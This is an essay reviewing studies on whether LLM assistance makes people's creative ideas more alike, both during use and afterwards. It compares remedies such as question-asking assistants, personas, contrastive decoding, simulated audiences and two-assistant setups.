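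The second experiment in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* tested convergent thinking. In each puzzle, the 640 participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For example, "shelf", "log" and "worm" go with "book". For the first three puzzles, some people saw GPT-4o's answer, others saw a list of words related to each clue, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before trying two more puzzles without help.

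People who had seen related words solved fewer of the later puzzles than people who never had help, by 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had seen answers did not differ significantly from those without help (p = 0.682). The degrees of freedom imply that the researchers counted each person's two puzzles as separate cases, which overstates the certainty a little. If the two results had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 10% too small, and the finding would still be significant.

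This experiment tests whether help leaves people less able to find an answer themselves, and they did seem to do worse after coaching. Each puzzle has one correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure originality or diversity.

In both experiments, the clear after-effects followed guidance, not ready-made answers, which is surprising because coaching sounds safer. But GPT-4o's guidance was a fixed block of text that people could not question, and in the word puzzles it was longer than the answers. The researchers suggest that it may have given people too much to take in. These results may not apply to Co-Ideator, which coaches very differently, asking designers about their own experience one question at a time.

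### A small group of follow-up studies

As well as estimating the average effect of AI, de Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. According to Dolan, the later work was also more alike, which de Rooij and Biskjaer call a possible "rub-off" effect. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The few studies behind it may well include Liu and colleagues' experiment, so we shouldn't count the pooled result as separate confirmation of Liu and colleagues' finding.

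### What could people be carrying over?

The simplest possible explanation is that people remember some of the model's answers and reuse them. But the students who used GPT-4 were asked about other objects before the sponge, so they would have needed ideas that also work for a sponge. "Turn it into a planter" would work for both a cup and a sponge, but most uses for a brick wouldn't work for a sponge.

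People might also carry over the model's wording. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in unscripted podcast conversations after its release. In their experiment with 496 people, a brief conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words, which they still used after an unrelated task. Two former users could therefore describe different ideas in more similar language, which might raise the ideas' similarity score if it is calculated from embeddings.

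Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with similar wording persisting after students stopped using the model. They also counted the character sequences that two answers shared, which measures wording more directly. On day 30, former users' answers shared about 60% more of these sequences than the other students' answers did. Longer lists would also raise this count, so it doesn't prove that the wording had carried over. Having people sort the ideas into categories, without knowing who wrote them, would have better tested whether the ideas themselves were alike.

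Habits are a more worrying possibility, because they could affect any later task. Ana might get used to starting each brief with a product and adding a motor to it. The after-effects of GPT-4o's strategies look somewhat like a habit, although they appeared only a minute or so after the help ended. A habit also can reduce collective diversity only if many people share it.

Former users might instead put in less effort. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes a study in which people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it got fewer questions right and skipped more than a control group. The control group had a sidebar of test tips in the first stage, so both groups had to adjust to a change, which makes it less likely that the interruption alone caused the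 drop.

Lower effort doesn't explain the creativity results as well. People who give up sooner should list fewer ideas, but in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* earlier help had no detectable effect on how many ideas people listed in the unassisted round. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, former users also covered about as many categories as the other participants, or more. It is also easier to give up on a reading question than on a three-minute list, because people can add even a silly idea to the list.

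Mikeda argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that routine use of AI redirects mental effort without reducing it. On this account, people get more practice working with the model and less support for judging whether an idea is original. They might write as many ideas as before but fail to notice which ones are common. Liu and colleagues found a little evidence against this when they asked students to pick the most creative idea on their own list. On day 7, former users chose about as accurately as the others (p = 0.842 for novelty). However, choosing the best of your own ideas isn't quite the same as knowing what everyone else will write.

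The gap could also come from practice that former users missed. Students who worked alone had five extra days of practice thinking of ideas unaided, so they may have become more varied while former users stayed the same. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, people without help maintained or slightly improved their individual diversity from round to round, while it declined in both groups that had help. Missed practice would still be a drawback of using a model, but it is different from harm, because anyone who spent those five days on something unrelated would also have missed it.

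Finally, the gap after a month may be largely chance. It comes from one short task with few people, and it was larger than the gap a day after people stopped using GPT-4. Habit seems the most natural explanation for the coaching results. For the results after a month, chance, longer lists and shared wording all seem at least as likely as a lasting change in how people think.

### Similar answers are not damaged creativity

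Some descriptions of this research go well beyond the data. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post, objects to the stronger claim that ChatGPT permanently damages creative ability. It points out that the lasting result is about how similar people's ideas are, not about what each person can do.

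The experiment also measured individual performance, and the results don't show that using GPT-4 harmed it. Former users lost most of the advantage that GPT-4 had given them, but on the unassisted tests, none of their ratings were significantly lower than those of students who had never had it. De Rooij and Biskjaer likewise told Dolan that their meta-analysis does not show that using AI reduces creativity.

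People were less original after GPT-4o gave them strategies, which is the best evidence of a loss in individuals. But the researchers measured originality about a minute after the help ended, so the result can't show that the loss lasts. A model trained on human ratings scored the originality. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's, but a panel of human raters would make the result more convincing.

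Gupta and Shabista (2026) argue in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that long-term loss should be taken seriously. They compare creative work with satellite navigation and say researchers have focused too much on what AI adds and too little on skills that may waste away. Their paper is theoretical and proposes ways to study the problem. The idea is reasonable, and the experiments so far can't rule it out. The students who used GPT-4 did so for ten tasks over five days, while a working designer might use a model every day for years. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers worry about generative AI's effect on cognition as well as culture, but evidence on the effects of years of use would have to cover much longer than a month.

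### A test that could separate the explanations

An experiment with designers could distinguish most of these explanations. Researchers would first give everyone a brief to work on alone, as a baseline. They would then randomly assign designers to solve one brief a week for two months with a model, to solve the same briefs without one, or to do no design exercises. Comparing the last two groups would show how much difference practice makes.

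All the designers would then solve two new briefs without a model, in a supervised room. One would resemble an earlier brief. For example, if the designers had already worked on carrying shopping upstairs, the new brief could be carrying laundry up from a basement, because a stair-climbing trolley would be a reasonable answer to both. The other new brief would be drying laundry in a small flat, for which a trolley is useless. Designers would submit sketches and written descriptions, and people who didn't know which group each designer was in would sort the sketches by kind of solution.

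| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Former users' solutions are more alike for the basement brief, but not for the drying brief |
| Remembered wording | Their descriptions are more alike, but their sketches are not |
| Learned habits | Their sketches are more alike for both briefs |
| Lower effort | They stop sooner and offer fewer solutions, unless the researchers pay for each distinct one |
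| Missed practice | They do about as well as people who did no exercises |
| Chance | The gap does not reappear when another team repeats the experiment |

Several of these could be true together, so the researchers would measure the size of each difference and not just look for the one best explanation. To see whether an effect fades, they should test half of each group the next day and the other half a month later, using the same briefs both times. If the briefs differed, a change over time could just be a difference between the two tasks, as it could with the sponge. The designers should also record any model use during that month.

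The baseline brief would reduce the number of people the experiment needs, multiplying it by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between designers' scores on the baseline and the final test. Without the baseline, detecting an after-effect half as large as the average effect in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis would take 560 people per group at each test date, the same as for an equally small effect of order. With a baseline correlation of 0.5, about 420 per group would be enough. Researchers who couldn't recruit that many could leave out the group that does no exercises, but then they couldn't tell a harmful habit from a lack of practice.

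## What reduces the narrowing?

The best-supported remedy is to have the model ask questions instead of giving an answer. In two experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI*, people who answered a model's questions produced more varied ideas than people whose model rewrote their idea in one go, but not more varied ideas than people with an ordinary chatbot. Other remedies make a model's output more varied, in one case more varied than the ideas of the same number of people. Most tests of those remedies measured only the output, so we don't know whether designers who read it would produce a wider range of solutions.

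### Questions instead of an answer

In the first experiment, 486 people in the UK each proposed a new use for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone, and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The rest wrote down an idea of their own and then got one of three kinds of help from the same model:

- **One answer.** The model rewrote the idea to make it more original and useful, and the person could edit the result.
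- **Suggestions.** The model offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop an idea further.
- **Questions.** The model offered facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields while the person worked towards three alternatives. It then asked questions about the one they chose.

Innovation staff at a carmaker rated the ideas. The diversity score is each idea's distance from the average of the other ideas in its group, so it measures collective diversity.

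| Help from GPT-4.1 | Diversity | Rated quality | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| One answer | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| None | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |

Ideas were much more varied with questions than with one answer (d = 0.76). Ordinary chat produced equally varied ideas, but the researchers think this may be partly because some of them strayed from the task. Such ideas raise the diversity score without adding usable solutions. Questions also led to better ideas than people produced alone, while ordinary chat did not.

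Answering questions felt about as demanding as working alone, so people who use a model to save effort would lose most of that benefit. In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, 90% of the people who got one answer simply accepted it.

In the second experiment, which is closer to design, 640 people proposed a product for university students that would cost less than £40. Questions again led to more varied ideas than one answer did, but by a smaller margin (d = 0.39). This is probably the fairer estimate, because everybody had the same limit on the length of their initial idea. In the first experiment, only the people who got one answer had to keep theirs to ten words, which left more for the model to fill in.

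The researchers also added a group whose model improved the idea over several steps. Questions had no clear advantage over this approach (d = 0.14, p = 0.400), so part of the benefit may come from working in stages rather than from the questions themselves. Ideas from ordinary chat were about half a standard deviation more varied than ideas from questions.

Suggestions had done poorly with car features, but in the other experiment they led to more varied ideas than questions did. The reported effect sizes imply a gap of roughly 0.65 standard deviations. However, raters judged those ideas no better than the ideas of people who worked alone, and students were less inclined to buy the resulting products than those of any other group. Questions were the only kind of help that did reasonably well on both variety and quality in both experiments.

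Neither experiment tested what people could do afterwards. That matters because *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* found that fixed coaching text from GPT-4o made people's later ideas less varied.

### An assistant that knows the user

As with Co-Ideator, questions could also help by giving the model details that differ from person to person.

*CreativityBot* (Kelley and Riedl, 2025) tested a version of this with people who had worked in design, marketing or product jobs. Participants took tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, answered about ten questions from an interviewing chatbot, and then wrote a marketing campaign of 300 to 400 words for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that received summaries of their interview and test results. The others had a GPT-4o assistant without that information.

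To measure variety, GPT-4o extracted short themes from each campaign. A theme counted as unique if its similarity to every other theme in the same group was below 0.75. The share of unique themes did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.23).

Kelley and Riedl put more emphasis on the most creative tenth, which 12.8% of people with the personalised assistant reached, compared with 5.7% of the others. Their percentages imply 11 people out of 86 and five out of 87. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.11, so it could well be due to chance.

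The exclusions are a bigger problem. Kelley and Riedl recruited 252 people but analysed only 173, excluding almost a third. (The exclusions they list add up to 80, one too many.) The largest excluded group, 43 people, had used another AI tool such as ChatGPT. If people with the generic assistant were more likely to switch to ChatGPT, excluding them made the two groups no longer comparable. The paper does not break down the exclusions by group.

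Both groups were interviewed, so the experiment tests only the effect of the assistant using their answers, not the effect of the interview itself. Personalisation raised the rated quality of the campaigns, mostly for people with little marketing experience. According to the reported estimates, the gain disappears for someone with about 12 of the 21 marketing skills the researchers counted.

Campaigns that GPT-4o wrote alone were far less varied than those of either group. The top 1% of these campaigns would have ranked below the median of the campaigns that people worked on. People seem to add a good deal of variety just by taking part.

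### Showing people which ideas are common

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that shows people which answers a model commonly gives. It asks the model the same question 12 times, turns the answers into embeddings, and draws them on a map that highlights where they cluster. Users can move a slider to generate new answers further from that cluster.

The slider works by comparing two models. Khan and Wester used a larger and a smaller version of Qwen2.5, and subtracted some of the smaller model's score for each possible next token from the larger model's score:

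$$s = s_{\text{large}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{small}}$$

The slider sets $\lambda$, and a token's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{s}$. Suppose the only options are "trolley" and "pulley", which the larger model scores at 4 and 3 and the smaller one at 3 and 1. With the slider at zero, "trolley" has a 73% chance. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores become 2.2 and 2.4, and the chance of "trolley" falls to 45%. Scores fall most for obvious ideas, which even the smaller model scores highly.

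The smaller model also assigns nonsense a low score, so subtraction alone produces gibberish. Khan and Wester therefore ban any token to which the larger model assigns a very low probability. They also penalise phrases that recur in the 12 answers.

For creative writing, a strong setting ($\lambda = 1.2$) increased the distance from the average answer from 0.27 to 0.50. This 85% increase is the low end of the headline 85–167% range, which Khan and Wester describe as an increase in "semantic diversity". The distance between the new answers rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. Across all task types, the answers' similarity to the prompt fell from 0.56 to 0.48, and the text became considerably harder for a language model to predict, a rough sign of worse fluency.

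The only evidence from people comes from 16 regular AI users who rated finished texts. They found the strong setting's texts more useful than ordinary ones (3.60 compared with 3.10 out of 5) and more coherent, despite the fluency scores. They produced nothing themselves, so we can't tell whether the map would change anybody's ideas.

The yellow zone could even backfire. Before hearing an explanation, only four of the 16 participants understood that it showed common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. Someone who read it that way would steer towards the ideas everybody else gets. Khan and Wester recommend clear labels such as "common", which seems an easy fix.

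### A simulated focus group

*Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also changes what the designer sees, by replacing one assistant's pictures with those of a simulated audience. The system, FocusGen, has 1,000 simulated people, each with details sampled from US census data and a life story written by a language model. The designer picks some of them and writes interview questions, such as what matters most to them in a bedroom. Each chosen person answers in character, has an image generator draw a design, then criticises the picture and revises it up to five times.

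Choi and colleagues compared sets of nine images on five tasks. The comparison images went through the same process, but with one generic assistant as the critic instead of the simulated audience. Distances between images were measured with CLIP, a program that makes embeddings of pictures. The average distance was 58% higher with the simulated audience (0.19, compared with 0.12). Twenty people who looked at the sets side by side also tended to find the simulated audience's images more varied.

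Preferences from real people still worked better than those from the simulated audience. When the researchers gave the image generator preferences from people who had answered an open-ended question, the distance was 0.26. The simulated audience therefore closed about half of the gap between the generic assistant and a human group. It came closest to the human group on user interfaces and packaging, and did worst on logos, interiors and food, where personal taste matters more.

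We also don't know which part of the simulated person reduces the narrowing. The system had far more text about each simulated person than about the generic assistant, and any long, varied text might have had some of the same effect.

Sixteen creative professionals tried FocusGen after doing the same task with their usual tool. One came across a coffee festival poster built around a caffeine molecule, an idea she said she would not have thought of. Choi and colleagues sensibly don't compare the two sessions, which used different image generators, produced different numbers of images, and took place in the same order for everyone.

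The professionals also ran into the main risk, which is that a simulated audience might give designers an idea they like but also a false impression of the real audience. Their ideas for a beauty fair mascot included robots only after they switched the simulated audience's gender.

### Giving each session a different starting point

FocusGen relies on personas, which designers can also use in an ordinary chatbot. Deng and colleagues explain that a persona should work because it goes into the prompt before the brief, so every token of the answer depends on it. If the persona is "a retired sailor", for example, words about ropes and rigging become more likely, though the model doesn't gain a sailor's experience.

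Suppose the sailor persona opens with a pulley 60% of the time, a hiker persona opens with a backpack 60% of the time, and each splits the remaining 40% equally between the other two ideas. A sailor session and a hiker session then open with the same idea 28% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 38% for two sessions without personas in the earlier example. But two ideas drawn from the sailor's probabilities match 44% of the time, so the personas make sessions differ more from one another while making each session more repetitive.

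Deng and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o's ideas for fitness products. They gave each of 99 sessions a different persona, chosen at random from a large public collection. One was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Together, the sessions covered 208 combinations of categories, the same number as 99 people did, compared with 89 without personas. Within a session, though, the number of new categories per idea fell from 1.02 to 0.88.

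Personas based on famous innovators worked less well than ordinary ones, perhaps because the training text tends to mention such people together. Sessions using 99 creative figures from the fitness industry covered 164 combinations. So a company that wants varied ideas would do better to use ordinary personas, such as a night nurse, than famous innovators such as Steve Jobs. Ordinary personas also had an advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was smaller.

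Personas widen a group's range of solutions only if different people use different ones. If a popular guide told every designer to use the sailor persona, they would all get more solutions that involve pulleys.

### Short titles before full ideas

To make a single list more varied, Deng and colleagues used a procedure with three steps, which the model carries out in one reply:

1. Write ten short titles.
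2. Revise the titles so that they are bolder and more different from each other.
3. Expand each title into a full idea.

The titles come first to limit how much early ideas influence later ones, since a title like "stair trolley" gives the model far less text to build on than a full paragraph. The request for difference comes next, when the model has all ten titles to compare, and works against its tendency to give typical answers.

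GPT-4o's new categories per idea rose from 1.02 to 1.35. In equal samples of 83, the procedure raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152, still below the 196 that people covered. Adding ordinary personas to the procedure raised GPT-4o's number to 240. This is the clearest case of a model producing a wider range than people, but Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the products were any good.

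The size of the gain also depends on how the model delivers its ideas. In the plain sessions, the model gave one idea at a time, while in the title procedure it gave all ten at once. When the researchers had the model work one idea at a time in both cases, combining titles and personas still produced the largest gain, but its advantage over personas alone was smaller.

Deng and colleagues tried the same procedure on people, and it didn't help. Eighty-three participants wrote ten short summaries and then revised them. These participants covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for people who had only listed ideas, and found new categories at almost exactly the same rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to abandon a line of thought on request.

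That may be true, but the instructions weren't quite the same. The model had to make its ideas different from each other, whereas people had to make each idea different from its own first version. Someone could follow that instruction by turning a trolley into a backpack and a backpack into a trolley, which would leave the set of ideas no more varied than before.

### Novel ideas can still be alike

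One easy remedy to try is to ask the model for something unusual. Carichon and colleagues tested 25 prompts on their 81 briefs. Two were plain requests for ideas, 19 followed methods that designers use with people, such as brainstorming and SCAMPER, and four were new prompts written for AI.

The novelty score is an idea's distance from the nearest idea that the plain prompts had produced. The best new prompt scored 0.525, while a plain prompt that produced lists of about the same length scored 0.468. Some of that gain comes from the measure itself, because a plain prompt's ideas naturally resemble other ideas from plain prompts. Variety within each list rose less, from 0.433 to 0.460.

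Long, elaborate methods had no consistent advantage over instructions of a sentence or two. Carichon and colleagues think most of the effect came from words such as "wild" and explicit instructions to leave conventional categories. A version of the engineering method TRIZ scored highest for novelty, at 0.542, but it produced only about nine ideas per list, compared with 24 for the plain prompt.

Different models' answers still resembled each other, and they leaned heavily towards digital technology. If five models all propose a stair-climbing drone instead of a trolley, each has moved far from the ordinary answer, but their answers are still alike. Khan and Wester's slider may have the same limitation, because thirty designers who use it to ask for something wild may all get similar ideas.

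### Two assistants instead of one

Switching to another company's model doesn't help much, since its answers tend to be similar, but giving two models different roles might. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked people to write two short essays, one creative and one argumentative, in about five minutes each. Some had no AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as a general assistant, and others had both models in separate roles. For the creative essay, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence.

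The researchers had a language model reduce each essay to three to five key points, then compared different people's points. This should remove much of the effect of writing style.

| Help | Similarity between people's key points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One general assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Using one assistant made people's points significantly more alike than using none (p = 0.033). With two assistants, similarity was almost as low as when people wrote alone. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so the benefit of a second assistant is promising but not established. Essays improved about equally with one assistant or two.

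The experiment changed both the number of models and their roles at once. Using one model for both roles would be cheaper, and Kumar and colleagues could add a group to test that setup.

Of 419 participants, 247 passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and one complained that the pop-up suggestions were distracting. The confusion and distraction may be worse in design work, because a designer is already keeping track of a brief, a sketch and several half-formed ideas.

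### Will a better list change the designs?

Of these remedies, researchers have tested only questions, personalisation and a second assistant on work that people produced with AI. Personas, short titles and unusual prompts changed what a model wrote, but nobody in those experiments went on to do design work with the output.

Making the model's list of ideas more varied should change the final designs less than it changes the list. Suppose that personas cut the chance that two model ideas match from 38% to 28%, as with the sailor and the hiker, and that half of all final designs come from the model. Then both designs come from the model in only a quarter of pairs. If the other pairs don't change, the overall chance of a match falls by 2.5 percentage points instead of ten.

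People may also choose the most familiar item on a varied list. One of Khan and Wester's participants said, "I would always choose coherence over creativity." If Ana and other designers have similar lists offering a trolley, a pulley and a drone, and each chooses the most familiar option, they will all build the trolley.

However, an unfamiliar idea that nobody uses can still prompt another one, so the effect could be larger than this arithmetic suggests. A fairly simple experiment would settle the question. Half of the designers would get ten ideas from an ordinary session, and the other half ten from a session with its own persona and the title procedure. The researchers would then compare the finished designs rather than the lists of ideas.

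Developers could also try to make models offer varied ideas by default, so that designers wouldn't need to know the right prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should behave, but none of the experiments here tests its effect on diversity or independent thinking. They all changed the prompts, the interface or the way a model picks its words, not its training. To test the guidance, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, with an instruction to protect variety as the only difference in their guidance, and give each version to a separate group of designers with the same brief.
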